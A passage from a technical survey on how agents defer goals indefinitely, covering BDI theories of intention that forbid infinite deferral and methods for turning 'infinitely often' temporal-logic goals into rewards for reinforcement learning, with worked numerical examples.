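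Another reply is that the problem lies in the goal rather than the reasoning. Utility stays at 1 however late the press comes, but drops to 0 if it never comes. If utility were continuous, so that sufficiently late events could make only a small difference, this drop would disappear, as it does with discounting. But continuity may misdescribe what people want. It implies that for some finite time $t$, a flourishing civilisation that lasts until $t$ and then dies is almost as good as one that never ends. With a discount of 0.1% a year, the first 4,603 years contain 99% of all possible value. Some people will accept this conclusion about pressing a button but not about the survival of a civilisation.

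### The sender and the button agent compared

Both agents consider skipping because they expect to act later. The sender's first program has no consistent behaviour, while the button agent behaves consistently and never presses the button.

The difference comes from how each agent predicts its own behavior. The sender's knowledge covers whole runs, so if its protocol never sends the bit, it knows this and can't keep believing that the bit will arrive. The button agent looks only one step ahead and relies on its successor's conclusions about the rest, so a false belief that someone will press the button can last forever. An agent that doesn't rely on anyone else's conclusions, such as one that reasons in ZFC, again has a reason to act, and so does an agent with an accurate view of the entire run.

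Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a human case that follows a different pattern. A man called Procrastinate has a book review to write but would rather play Farmville. If he assumes that he will work on the review later, it is best to play now, which undermines the assumption. If he assumes that he will keep playing, there is no point in starting the review, so he plays, which confirms the assumption. He ends up correctly predicting that he will keep playing. Unlike the button agent, he prefers the alternative to the task, and he can't stay optimistic about his later action once he reflects on it.

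The counterfactual test doesn't work for the button agent without changes. Suppose the agent waits exactly when the button would still get pressed if it waited now. Its state is the same after waiting as before. If it presses in this state, it would also press one step later, so the rule has it wait. If it waits in this state, the button would never get pressed, so the rule has it press. Both cases are contradictory, and the agent has the same problem as the sender with the faulty program. Adding a clock is enough to avoid the contradiction, since "press at step 10 and at no other step" passes the test. A record of the agent's last action also works, if the agent would never press after once failing to. In both cases, the agent must be able to distinguish the present step from the next one, and it must really never press after missing its chance.

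## Theories of intention that forbid infinite deferral

Halpern and Moses repaired the message sender's program by changing its test. Theories of intention instead restrict the agent's state of mind by forbidding it to intend something forever. If the agent also can't drop an intention until it believes it has succeeded, it seems that it must eventually succeed.

These theories, called BDI theories, describe an agent by its beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions. Their main idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions are partial plans an agent has committed to, and can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Commitment saves the agent from rethinking everything at each step, but an agent can also keep an intention without acting on it.

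### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built intentions out of beliefs and goals. As Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out their definition, an agent has a *persistent goal* that $p$ if three conditions hold:

1. The agent has the goal that $p$ be true later but not now, written $\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}\ p)$.
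2. It believes that $p$ is false now.
3. Before it drops the goal, it will come to believe either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true.

An intention is a persistent goal to bring about $p$ by an action that the agent believed it was about to take, so achieving $p$ by accident doesn't count.

Condition 3 limits when the agent may drop the goal, but it lets the agent keep the goal forever. Cohen and Levesque therefore added an assumption called "No infinite persistence":

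$$F\,\neg\,\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}\ p).$$

Suppose the robot from the earlier sections has the persistent goal of pressing its button, never comes to believe that it will never press it, and is right whenever it believes it has pressed it. By the new assumption, the robot drops the goal at some step. By condition 3, it must first have come to believe either that it has pressed the button or that it never will. We have excluded the second belief, so it believes it has pressed the button, and since that belief is right, it has. Cohen and Levesque proved this for any $p$, in a theorem called "From persistence to eventualities".

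A robot that waits forever would keep its goal forever, but by assumption no goal lasts that long. The argument excludes the run without referring to anything the robot does or identifying the step at which it should have acted.

### Axiom AI8 and three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal. In their logic, time branches, so each moment has many possible futures. A statement about a future is *inevitable* if it holds on every branch and *optional* if it holds on at least one. Their eighth axiom, AI8, is headed "No Infinite Deferral":

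$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \to \text{inevitable } F\,\neg\,\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi).$$

Whatever happens, an agent that intends $\varphi$ will at some time not intend it. The axiom becomes useful in combination with a rule about when the agent may stop. Let $I$ stand for $\mathrm{INTEND}(\text{inevitable } F\varphi)$, the intention that $\varphi$ come about on every branch. A *blindly committed* agent satisfies

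$$I \to \text{inevitable}\,\bigl(I\ U\ \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)$ means that the agent believes $\varphi$. The "until" here is weaker than the one in LTL, since it also holds if $I$ lasts forever and the belief never comes. Rao and Georgeff prove in three steps that such an agent eventually believes it has succeeded:

1. Suppose that the agent has the intention $I$. By blind commitment, on every branch it either keeps $I$ until it believes $\varphi$, or keeps $I$ forever.
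2. By AI8, no branch exists on which it keeps $I$ forever.
3. So on every branch it eventually believes $\varphi$.

They also define two less stubborn kinds of agent, for which the same conclusion needs a further premise.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | Further premise |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes $\varphi$ | None |
| Single-minded | It believes $\varphi$, or no longer believes that $\varphi$ is achievable | It goes on believing that $\varphi$ is achievable until it believes $\varphi$ |
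| Open-minded | It believes $\varphi$, or no longer has achieving $\varphi$ as a goal | It keeps the goal until it believes $\varphi$ |

For the agent's belief in success to guarantee actual success, the agent must also be *competent*, meaning that all its beliefs are true. Rao and Georgeff call this difficult for real agents, because it includes beliefs about the future. They suggest requiring only that beliefs about the present be true.

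They acknowledge that these results are weak. Another of their axioms, AI3, requires an agent to perform any basic action it intends to perform now, but the proofs never use it, so the conclusion holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. The further premises for the other two kinds of agent also have to hold in the real world, where the agent can't enforce them.

A third theorem, meant to fix this, concerns a single-minded agent that intends some basic action at every step and doesn't forget, after acting, what it believed it could still achieve. The agent then never loses its belief that $\varphi$ is achievable, which supplies the missing premise. But the theorem doesn't require the intended actions to be related to $\varphi$. The robot could intend to wait at every step, carry out that intention, and correctly believe after each wait that it can still press. It would meet the theorem's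 conditions on action and memory, so by the theorem it will eventually believe it has pressed. If its beliefs are true, this contradicts its waiting forever, and AI8 again excludes the run. At each step, the intention to wait is compatible with the intention to press eventually.

### What the axiom leaves open

AI8 is itself an "eventually" statement and sets no deadline, so a robot complies even if it holds its intention for a million steps before pressing the button. It also complies if it holds the intention for three steps and then forgets about the button. Commitment is supposed to prevent this, but each kind still lets a robot drop the intention without pressing. A blindly committed robot with a faulty sensor may wrongly believe that it has pressed the button. A single-minded robot may stop believing that it can. If it loses that belief for one step in every hundred, dropping the intention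 and taking it up again at the next step, it can comply with both AI8 and single-minded commitment forever without ever pressing the button.

AI8 is also too strong if taken literally. In Rao and Georgeff's semantics, an agent always intends every logical truth, such as "the button is pressed or it isn't", and can't drop these intentions. The axiom also makes agents drop intentions to maintain something, such as keeping a room warm. Rao and Georgeff suggest restricting the axiom to statements about actions because of this second problem, and the restriction would also solve the first.

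One might want a less arbitrary rule for when to stop. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, gives the example of Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Joe believes neither that he has reached Mars nor that he never will, so he couldn't quit if going there were a persistent goal. (Cohen and Levesque also let an agent drop an intention when its reason for it lapses, but Joe's reason, such as wanting to be in the history books, may still hold.) Singh proposes giving a commitment a size, meaning how much effort the agent is willing to put in. The agent reconsiders when it has put in well over that amount, or has tried every method it knows that is safe enough and takes little enough effort.

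A budget works better for agents that try and fail than for agents that postpone. If waiting uses none of the robot's budget, the budget never runs out. If each wait uses 1 unit of a budget of 100, the robot has to reconsider after roughly 100 waits, but it may then renew the intention with a fresh budget.

### Success without trying

Singh's best-known objection, which Creel quotes from a 1992 paper, concerns Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor. Singh can easily have a persistent goal that Kohl be on top of Mount Everest, never come to believe that Kohl won't get there, and always be right when he believes that Kohl is there. Cohen and Levesque's theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither Singh nor Kohl tries to bring this about and Kohl doesn't know that anyone had this goal.

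The theory assumes that goals don't last forever, but Singh pointed out that this doesn't prevent procrastination. He also noted that the theory has no fairness assumption by which repeated attempts eventually succeed. *Combining Intentions and Know-How* extends his criticism to Rao and Georgeff. An agent may eventually drop its intention, but this change inside the agent can't force events in the outside world. Both theories derive success by making the dropping of an intention depend on true beliefs about success, and then assuming that the agent will drop it. Singh thinks this is backwards, because persistence can't make up for a lack of ability.

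In Singh's own theory, by contrast, an agent may intend something forever without ever achieving it, as he states in *Intentions*. He derives success from know-how instead. An agent knows how to achieve $p$ if it has a finite tree of actions, with a next action for each outcome, that leads to $p$ on every branch. Its strategy *selects* an action if, however that action turns out, the agent will either have succeeded or still know how to succeed. Singh also assumes that if the strategy selects any actions, the agent performs one of them. *Combining Intentions and Know-How* derives from these premises that an agent that intends $p$ and knows how to achieve it does achieve it. If agents drop intentions once they succeed, such an agent also eventually drops its intention to achieve $p$, which the other theories had to assume.

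This explains success better, but it appears to have the same gap as the rule that let the robot take any action with the highest value. After waiting, the robot still knows how to press, so its strategy selects waiting as well as pressing. Singh's proof works through the tree branch by branch, so it holds if the agent sticks to one tree. But the rule lets the agent start a new tree, such as "wait, then press", at every step and never press. Singh's example is Buridan's donkey, which starves between two equally tempting bales of hay. He says the rule makes the donkey choose a bale, assuming that its strategy selects only steps towards one of them. If standing still also qualified, the donkey could put off eating until it was almost too weak to walk.

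### Creel's reply

Creel accepts the Everest objection and separates two senses of intending. An agent *weakly* intends $p$ if it has a persistent goal of bringing $p$ about by its own action, with or without a plan. It *strongly* intends $p$ if it also believes it is now carrying out a course of action that will bring $p$ about. The distinction also helps with another of Singh's examples, in which a café worker has one order for tea and one for coffee and picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour. He intends to serve both drinks but has no settled plan for either.

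Procrastination is then the failure to get from weak to strong intention, and a new assumption rules it out. In the version that Creel, Menzel and Ioerger published in 2007, under the same title as Creel's thesis, it says that if an agent has a persistent goal that $p$, and won't come to believe $p$ impossible before dropping the goal, then

$$F\,\mathrm{INTEND}'(p),$$

where $\mathrm{INTEND}'$ is strong intention. If the agent is also right in believing that its plan will work, $p$ comes true.

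Under this assumption, an agent that wants Kohl on Everest must at some point believe that it is getting him there, and it can fail if that belief is false. Success therefore depends on the agent's plans, which answers the complaint that nobody has to try. But the assumption is itself an "eventually" statement, so it allows any finite delay before the agent forms its plan. The plan can also consist of a million waits followed by a press, because the definition allows any sequence of actions.

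The thesis also keeps a version of the old assumption that no weak intention lasts forever. Creel concedes that this assumption by itself might lead to theorems like the one Singh attacked, and says that forbidding deferral eliminates the problem. But adding an assumption to a logic of this kind never removes a theorem, so forbidding deferral can only supply a more sensible reason for the agent's success.

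### The Little Nell problem

A rule that makes agents keep their intentions is also relevant to a puzzle that Drew McDermott published in 1982. Nell is tied to the railway tracks and a train is coming. Dudley, who reasons about the future with a program that keeps his beliefs consistent, concludes that she will die unless he acts, so he plans to rescue her. He expects the plan to work, so he now believes she will be safe. But then he has no reason for the plan, so he drops it. He concludes again that she will die, plans again, and so on until the train arrives.

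Rao and Georgeff argue that their agents do not drop an intention just because they expect to succeed. Dudley can work out that he will save Nell if he does only what he intends and keeps his beliefs, but that he may fail if something forces him to act otherwise. Because his confidence depends on his carrying out the intention, it gives him no reason to drop it. In their branching model of time, an agent that intends something has to believe only that success is possible, and can still consider futures in which it fails.

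Whether commitment protects Nell depends on how Dudley words his intention. If he intends that she be off the tracks, he has to keep the intention until he believes she is off them, not just that she soon will be. If he intends that it become certain that she will survive, an overconfident Dudley may believe this has happened as soon as he has a plan, and then even blind commitment lets him drop the intention. The counterfactual test for the message sender would catch this mistake, because Nell wouldn't survive if he stayed where he was.

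### Running an "eventually" as a program

The axioms so far describe agents, but an agent can also execute temporal formulas directly, treating each "eventually" as a task on its list. Agents written in Michael Fisher's language Concurrent MetateM do this. As Creel describes it, a program consists of rules, each with a condition about the past on the left and a consequence about the present and future on the right. Each agent runs as a separate process and communicates by broadcasting messages.

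One example is the rule that if a client has asked for a resource, the agent will eventually grant it. The interpreter tries to grant the resource immediately. If another rule prevents this, the interpreter keeps the grant as an outstanding commitment and tries again at the next step. The formula itself permits any delay, so the promptness comes from how the interpreter chooses what to do at each step.

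When commitments compete, the order in which an agent serves them can determine whether one is postponed forever. Suppose the agent can make one grant per step. Clients A and B both ask at step 1, B is served first, and B asks again at every later step. An interpreter that serves the newest request first will keep serving B and never serve A. MetateM's usual strategy serves the oldest request first, so A gets its grant at step 2. Under this strategy, a request with $k$ older ones ahead of it waits at most $k$ further steps, as long as nothing else blocks the grants.

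That condition can fail even when the agent could remove the obstacle itself. Suppose the robot can press only if it extended its arm in the previous step, and no rule tells it to extend the arm. An interpreter that considers only the current step finds pressing impossible, carries the commitment forward, and does the same at the next step. The commitment stays at the top of the list forever, although two actions would fulfil it. To find them, the interpreter has to look ahead, or detect that it is repeating itself and go back to try another choice, but going back can't undo messages it has already broadcast.

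## Turning "infinitely often" into rewards a learning agent can use

A MetateM interpreter executes temporal formulas directly. Most learning agents can't, because methods such as Q-learning need a numerical reward after every step. A designer who wants such an agent to do something infinitely often therefore has to translate that goal into rewards.

The obvious approach is to form the product of the MDP and a Büchi automaton and give the agent a reward of 1 for every accepting transition. A run then receives infinitely many rewards if and only if it meets the goal. But to rank policies by total reward, the designer has to make the infinite sums finite, and doing this with ordinary discounting can change which policy is best.

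### One reward per visit

Suppose a robot has to complete a patrol infinitely often. The safe route takes 10 steps per round. As in the office patrol described earlier, a hanging wire blocks a shortcut, and the robot can try to repair it. If the repair works, which has probability 4/5, each round takes 5 steps. If it fails, the robot disables itself permanently. The robot meets the goal with probability 1 if it takes the safe route and 4/5 if it tries the repair, so it should take the safe route.

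With a reward of 1 at the end of each round and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the two choices earn

$$\text{safe: } \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}} \approx 0.54, \qquad \text{repair: } \frac45\cdot\frac{\gamma^{5}}{1-\gamma^{5}} \approx 1.15.$$

So the robot attempts the repair, and raising the discount factor doesn't change that choice. The repair earns $0.8\,(1+\gamma^{-5})$ times as much as the safe route, which is more than 1.6 times as much for every $\gamma$ below 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the comparison comes down to average reward per step, which is 0.16 for the repair and 0.10 for the safe route. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot would attempt the repair even if it worked only 38% of the time.

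Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give a similar example. One action leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every two steps. The other leads with probability $\alpha$ to an accepting state that it revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. They conclude that for $\alpha$ above 1/2 no discount factor prevents the agent from gambling. This claim is slightly too strong, because both actions can bring their first reward equally soon. By their own formula, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the expected discounted reward is 1.33 for the safe action and 1.2 for the gamble. But the gamble has the higher value once $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3, so a designer who raises $\gamma$ past that point to make the agent more farsighted gets the wrong policy.

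According to *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), Sadigh and colleagues were the first to apply model-free learning (learning without estimating the transition probabilities) to such goals, in 2014. They translated the goal into rewards using a deterministic Rabin automaton. This automaton has a list of pairs of transition sets $(B_i, G_i)$ and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in $B_i$ only finitely often and transitions in $G_i$ infinitely often. For a chosen pair, the agent loses reward when it takes a transition in $B_i$ and gains reward when it takes one in $G_i$. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy meets the goal with certainty, then for some pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1 make every reward-maximising policy do so too.

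Hahn and colleagues refuted this with two small examples. In one, $B$ is empty, so no penalty ever applies, and the agent takes a risky action for the same reason as the robot with the wire.

The other example has four cells in a square. The robot has to settle in one of the two cells next to its starting corner and must never enter the opposite corner. It can rest or move, and a move takes it along the row with probability $p$ and along the column otherwise. Moving once and then resting forever always meets the goal. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two good cells. A robot that learns from one pair therefore leaves the other good cell to try again, and risks landing in the forbidden corner. With $p = 1/2$, it reaches the rewarded cell only two times out of three.

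### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues replaced the stream of rewards with a single undiscounted reward. The designer picks a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. After each accepting transition, the run ends with probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues as before. When the run ends, the agent receives a reward of 1. This turns the goal of taking accepting transitions infinitely often into a reachability objective whose target is the end of the run.

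On the safe patrol, every round gives the robot another chance to exit, so it exits with probability 1. If it attempts the repair, it exits with probability 4/5. The safe route is therefore better for every $\zeta$, however fast the rounds are.

The comparison is harder if a policy can make accepting transitions for a while and then fail. Let $a$ be the probability that a policy meets the goal and $p(\zeta)$ the probability that it collects the reward. For policies that choose by the current product state alone,

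$$a \ \leq\ p(\zeta) \ \leq\ a + (1-\zeta)\,f,$$

where $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the states it will keep revisiting. The lower bound holds because a run with infinitely many chances to exit almost surely takes one. The upper bound holds because a failing run can collect the reward only through an early exit, and each accepting transition before the run settles adds at most $1-\zeta$ to the probability of that. So if the best policy meets the goal with a probability at least $\delta$ higher than any policy that isn't optimal, every $\zeta$ with $(1-\zeta)f < \delta$ gives the right answer, where $f$ is now the largest value for any policy. With $f = 20$ and $\delta = 0.2$, $\zeta$ has to be above 0.99.

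If some policy meets the goal with certainty, any $\zeta$ works in theory, but learning can still fail. Hahn and colleagues built a 41-state test called *deferred*, in which the agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all the way along but ends where no more are possible. The second has none until it reaches a place where the agent can make them forever. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, the chance of exiting on it is $1-\zeta^{20}$, which is 0.999999 for $\zeta = 0.5$, 0.88 for $\zeta = 0.9$ and 0.002 for $\zeta = 0.9999$. The second chain has value 1 for any $\zeta$, so it is always better, but with a low $\zeta$ the difference is too small for a learning algorithm to detect.

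They trained Q-learning on this test for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged five runs for each $\zeta$. When $\zeta$ was near 0, Q-learning estimated the two chains to be equally good. Their program, Mungojerrie, chooses at random among actions with equal estimates, so the resulting policy met the goal half the time. As $\zeta$ rose, the success rate jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for the wrong chain kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at $\zeta = 0.9999$. A model checker with full access to the MDP confirmed the probabilities the algorithm had learned on all 21 of their test models, the largest of which had 122 states.

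### Automata that don't need to know the future

The random exit needs one of the good-for-MDPs automata introduced earlier. With other nondeterministic automata, the agent's chance of success in the product can drop to zero.

Suppose the environment tosses a coin at every step, and the automaton has to move to a state "heads next" or "tails next" before each toss. It has an accepting transition if the toss matches the state, and no transition otherwise. For any sequence of tosses, some run of the automaton matches every toss, so the automaton accepts every sequence and the goal holds with probability 1. But an agent that has to choose these states in the product guesses the first $n$ tosses correctly with probability $2^{-n}$, so its best probability of success is 0.

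Deterministic Büchi automata avoid guessing but can't express some omega-regular goals, such as $FG\,\textit{yellow}$, which requires the robot to stay in a yellow zone forever from some point on. Deterministic Rabin automata can express all of them, but using several pairs causes the trouble with the square of four cells. Hahn and colleagues therefore used limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which may guess only before the first accepting transition. Not every automaton of this type is good for MDPs, but standard constructions produce ones that are.

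For $FG\,\textit{yellow}$, such an automaton starts in a waiting state. At any step, the agent may make the automaton jump to an accepting state, where it stays as long as the robot stays in the yellow zone. If the robot leaves the zone after the jump, the automaton moves to a dead state. The agent can see where it is and what it plans to do, so it can choose a good moment to jump. If it jumps too early during training, it fails that episode and can try again in the next.

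The agent can also postpone the jump. A robot that stands in the yellow zone forever meets the original goal whether or not it jumps, but it gets no reward until it jumps. With a random exit, jumping at step 1,000,000 is worth as much as jumping at step 1, so the agent has no reason to jump sooner, just as the robot that only maximised its chance of pressing the button had no reason to press it sooner.

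### Two discount factors

Undiscounted learning has another difficulty, which the jamming button illustrated: Q-learning can settle on wrong values and stay there. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, object to the random exit for this reason. They brought back discounting, with one factor for accepting states and another for the rest:

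$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \Gamma(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, and $\Gamma(s)$ is the factor by which passing through $s$ reduces all later rewards. The rewards have the size $1-\gamma_B$ so that an agent in an accepting state at every step earns 1 in total. Both factors approach 1, but at different speeds:

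$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1^-}\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} = 0.$$

To see what this condition does, consider a robot that is in an accepting state once every $N$ steps. Starting from such a state, it earns

$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{N-1}} \ \approx\ \frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,\dfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}},$$

where the approximation holds as long as $(N-1)(1-\gamma)$ is small. If the two factors are equal, this is about $1/N$, and the robot is back to comparing average rewards per step. The limit condition makes the fraction in the denominator shrink to zero, so that the value approaches 1 for every $N$. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that the value of any policy that chooses by the product state then converges to its probability of meeting the goal. It follows that, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the policy with the highest value also has the highest probability of success.

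Their experiments used $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$. With these factors the safe patrol is worth 0.991 and the repair 0.797, so the robot now chooses correctly.

Bozkurt and colleagues trained robots for 100,000 episodes in two 20-cell grids, where a move went sideways with probability 0.2. One robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 20% risk, and the robot learned a longer one that almost surely avoids that risk. The other robot had to go back and forth between a baby and its charger, avoid a dangerous area, and fetch an adult whenever the baby woke up. It learned to alternate between the baby and the charger. The automaton for this task has 47 states, so the product has 940. After 100,000 episodes, the learned values were still visibly off for two cells in the first grid from which the robot might slip into an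 unsafe cell.

### Discounting only at visits

Voloshin and colleagues need only one discount factor. In their scheme, called *eventual discounting*, the agent receives 1 at every accepting state, and only accepting states reduce later rewards. The value of a policy is the expected value of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \Gamma_i\,\mathbf{1}[\,b_i \text{ accepting}\,], \qquad \Gamma_i = \prod_{t=0}^{i-1}\gamma(b_t), \qquad \gamma(b_t) = \begin{cases}\gamma & \text{if } b_t \text{ is accepting}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

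where $b_i$ is the automaton's state at step $i$. The first visit earns 1, the second $\gamma$, the third $\gamma^2$, and so on, regardless of when they happen. A run with infinitely many visits therefore earns $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the safe patrol earns 10 and the repair $0.8 \times 10 = 8$.

This is the random exit in another form. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) had kept the exit but given the agent a reward of 1 at every accepting transition instead of only at the last one. The agent survives $i$ accepting transitions with probability $\zeta^i$ and gets the next reward with that probability, so its expected reward is the sum above with $\zeta$ in place of $\gamma$. The paper proved that this sum is always $1/(1-\zeta)$ times the probability of reaching the exit, so the two schemes rank all policies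 in the same way.

Voloshin and colleagues added a bound on the error. For any $\gamma$, the policy with the highest value has a probability of success at most

$$2\,\log(1/\gamma)\,\sup_\pi O_\pi$$

below the best possible one, where $O_\pi$ is the average number of accepting visits that policy $\pi$ makes on runs that fail. If failing runs make at most 20 visits on average, the bound is 0.40 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.004 for $\gamma = 0.9999$.

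$O_\pi$ may have no upper limit if there are infinitely many policies. Policies can then make arbitrarily many visits before they fail, and Voloshin and colleagues describe such policies as indistinguishable from the best ones "until the heat death of the universe". This can't happen in a finite product, because some policy without extra memory is optimal and there are only finitely many deterministic policies of that kind.

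The table compares the schemes on the patrol and on a third option, a safe route that takes 1,000 steps per round. The values for eventual discounting are multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put them on the same scale as probabilities.

| Route | Chance of meeting the goal | One reward per visit, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Random exit, any $\zeta$ | Two factors, $0.99$ and $0.99999$ | Eventual discounting, any $\gamma$ |
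|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 10 steps per round | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Repair, then 5 steps per round | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.8 | 0.797 | 0.8 |
| Safe, 1,000 steps per round | 1 | $1.7 \times 10^{-46}$ | 1 | 0.499 | 1 |

### Time between visits costs nothing

The random exit and eventual discounting give the slow route the same value as the fast one. A robot that completes its rounds after 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000 and so on would get this value too. Voloshin and colleagues intended this. They call the average number of steps between visits "irrelevant", which is true for the formula $GF\,p$. But the agent is again indifferent to delay, as it was in the button example before discounting.

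The smallest example, from Hahn and colleagues, has the same tie as the button. It is a single product state with two loops, one accepting and one not, and both have value 1. Mungojerrie chooses randomly among the best actions, which guarantees infinitely many visits to the accepting loop but can make them rare. With 99 non-accepting loops and one accepting loop, the agent waits 100 steps on average for each visit.

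During training, the agent may look more eager to move than its final values justify. If all estimates start at 0, the estimate for an action that leaves the agent in the same state can rise only by moving toward the best estimate in that state. It lags behind the best estimate at first, so the agent prefers to move. With more training, the two estimates converge and this reason to move disappears.

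With the factors from the experiments, the two-factor scheme values the fast safe route at 0.991 and the slow one at 0.499. It therefore favours the faster route, but it also ranks the slow one below the repair, which meets the goal only 80% of the time. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999999 corrects this by lifting the slow route to 0.990. The fast one is then worth 0.9999, so a robot that takes a hundred times as long for each round loses only 1% of the value. If the learned estimates are off by more than that, the preference for speed has no effect. The choice of $\gamma$ depends on how long the rounds take, which the designer may not know. No fixed choice of parameters works in every unknown environment, and this limit applies to any translation into discounted rewards.

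Training can also favour speed by accident. Voloshin and colleagues' version for continuous actions adds up rewards until the episode ends, after 20 to 500 steps in their experiments, so a policy that fits more visits into an episode earns more. This discourages dawdling but can bring back the mistake with the wire. In an episode of 50 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe patrol completes 5 rounds and earns 4.90. The repair allows 10 rounds if it works, and its average reward, counting failures, is 7.65. The safe route earns more than the repair only in episodes of about 1,380 steps or more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, about 140 steps are enough, but a lower $\gamma$ makes it harder to tell good policies from those that fail after many visits.

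### Rewards that arrive too late

A learning agent also has to come across a reward before it can learn from it. With a random exit and $\zeta = 0.99$, the reward comes after 100 accepting transitions on average, or 1,000 steps on the safe patrol. With $\zeta = 0.9999$, the average on the same patrol is 100,000 steps. With this higher $\zeta$, the agent would get a reward in less than 1% of 80-step episodes, even if every transition were accepting.

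This was the reason for the 2020 version, which gives the agent a reward of 1 at every accepting transition. On the safe patrol, the first reward therefore comes after 10 steps, whatever the value of $\zeta$. Hahn and colleagues proved that the change doesn't affect which policy is best, but the paper reports no experiments. The change helps only once the agent reaches an accepting transition. If the automaton requires the robot to visit five rooms in the right order first, an untrained robot may wander for a very long time without earning a reward.

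### Reusing experience with another automaton state

The designer knows the automaton completely, though not how the world behaves. Voloshin and colleagues use this in a method called LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER). In experience replay, the agent stores what has happened and learns from it repeatedly. Whenever the robot makes a move, LCER works out what the automaton would have done from each of its states and stores all the results.

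The robot that has to visit rooms A and B in turn may wander into B while the automaton is in "A next". This earns no reward, because B doesn't count until the robot has been to A. The method also stores a copy of the same move with the automaton in "B next", where entering B completes a round and earns a reward of 1. This lets the robot learn how to get to B before it has ever completed a round. The copies are accurate because the automaton's state doesn't affect how the robot moves. Jumps such as the one for $FG\,\textit{yellow}$ are even easier to add, because they don't move the robot.

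Voloshin and colleagues tested LCER on seven tasks in four simulated worlds: a 10-by-10 grid, a Pac-Man maze with a ghost, a flat world with coloured zones, and a driving simulator. They ran each task with 10 random seeds, with and without the extra copies. The copies clearly improved learning on every task except the driving one. The evidence for the final policies is weaker. The team judged them by looking at sample paths, because there is no general way to calculate the probability of success in continuous worlds.

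In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) calculated it exactly by using only finite worlds and analyzing the learned policies with the model checker PRISM. They combined the same kind of copying with a counter of accepting visits. The reward for a visit starts near zero and grows with the count up to a limit $K$. A path with a few easy visits before a dead end therefore earns little, which gives the agent a reason to look further.

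One of their tasks is set on a frozen lake of 64 tiles, where each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The robot has to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole. With copying, it learned the best policy in about 150,000 steps. Three earlier methods, including the random exit and the two discount factors, had barely begun to improve after 1.2 million. In an office with icy patches, copying took more computation per step but shortened the total learning time. The average time to reach the best policy was 96.8 seconds with the counter alone, 70.2 with copying alone and 27.5 with both. Shao and Kwiatkowska repeated every experiment 100 times, so chance is unlikely to explain such differences.

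They also tried to give designers a rule for choosing the parameters. Let $C_\varnothing$ be the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run gets stuck, $C_F$ the expected number of non-accepting states before a successful run settles, and $N$ the expected number of steps between visits after that. Their proof sketch sets the largest reward to $1/C_\varnothing$ and

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{C_\varnothing N + C_F}.$$

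In their smallest example, $C_\varnothing$ and $C_F$ are about 10 and $N$ is 1, so $\gamma = 0.95$ is enough. If $N$ were 1,000, $\gamma$ would have to be 0.9999. The designer wrote "infinitely often" partly to avoid estimating delays, but still has to estimate them to set the discount factor.

Shao and Kwiatkowska say that a designer who knows only the number of states $|S|$ and the smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$ can use $|S|/p_{\min}$ as an upper bound for both $C_\varnothing$ and $C_F$. In general this is much too low. Suppose a robot has to get through 20 doors in a row before it reaches a dead end, each attempt sends it back to the first door with probability 1/2, and the first door counts as an accepting state. The robot visits that state $2^{20}$ times on average, or about a million, but $|S|/p_{\min}$ is only 42. Their experiments don't depend on this bound, since they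 used a largest reward of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$ throughout. On the smallest example, some looser settings also worked, but the method failed with a largest reward of 0.5 or with $\gamma = 0.9$.

### Rewarding progress towards the next visit

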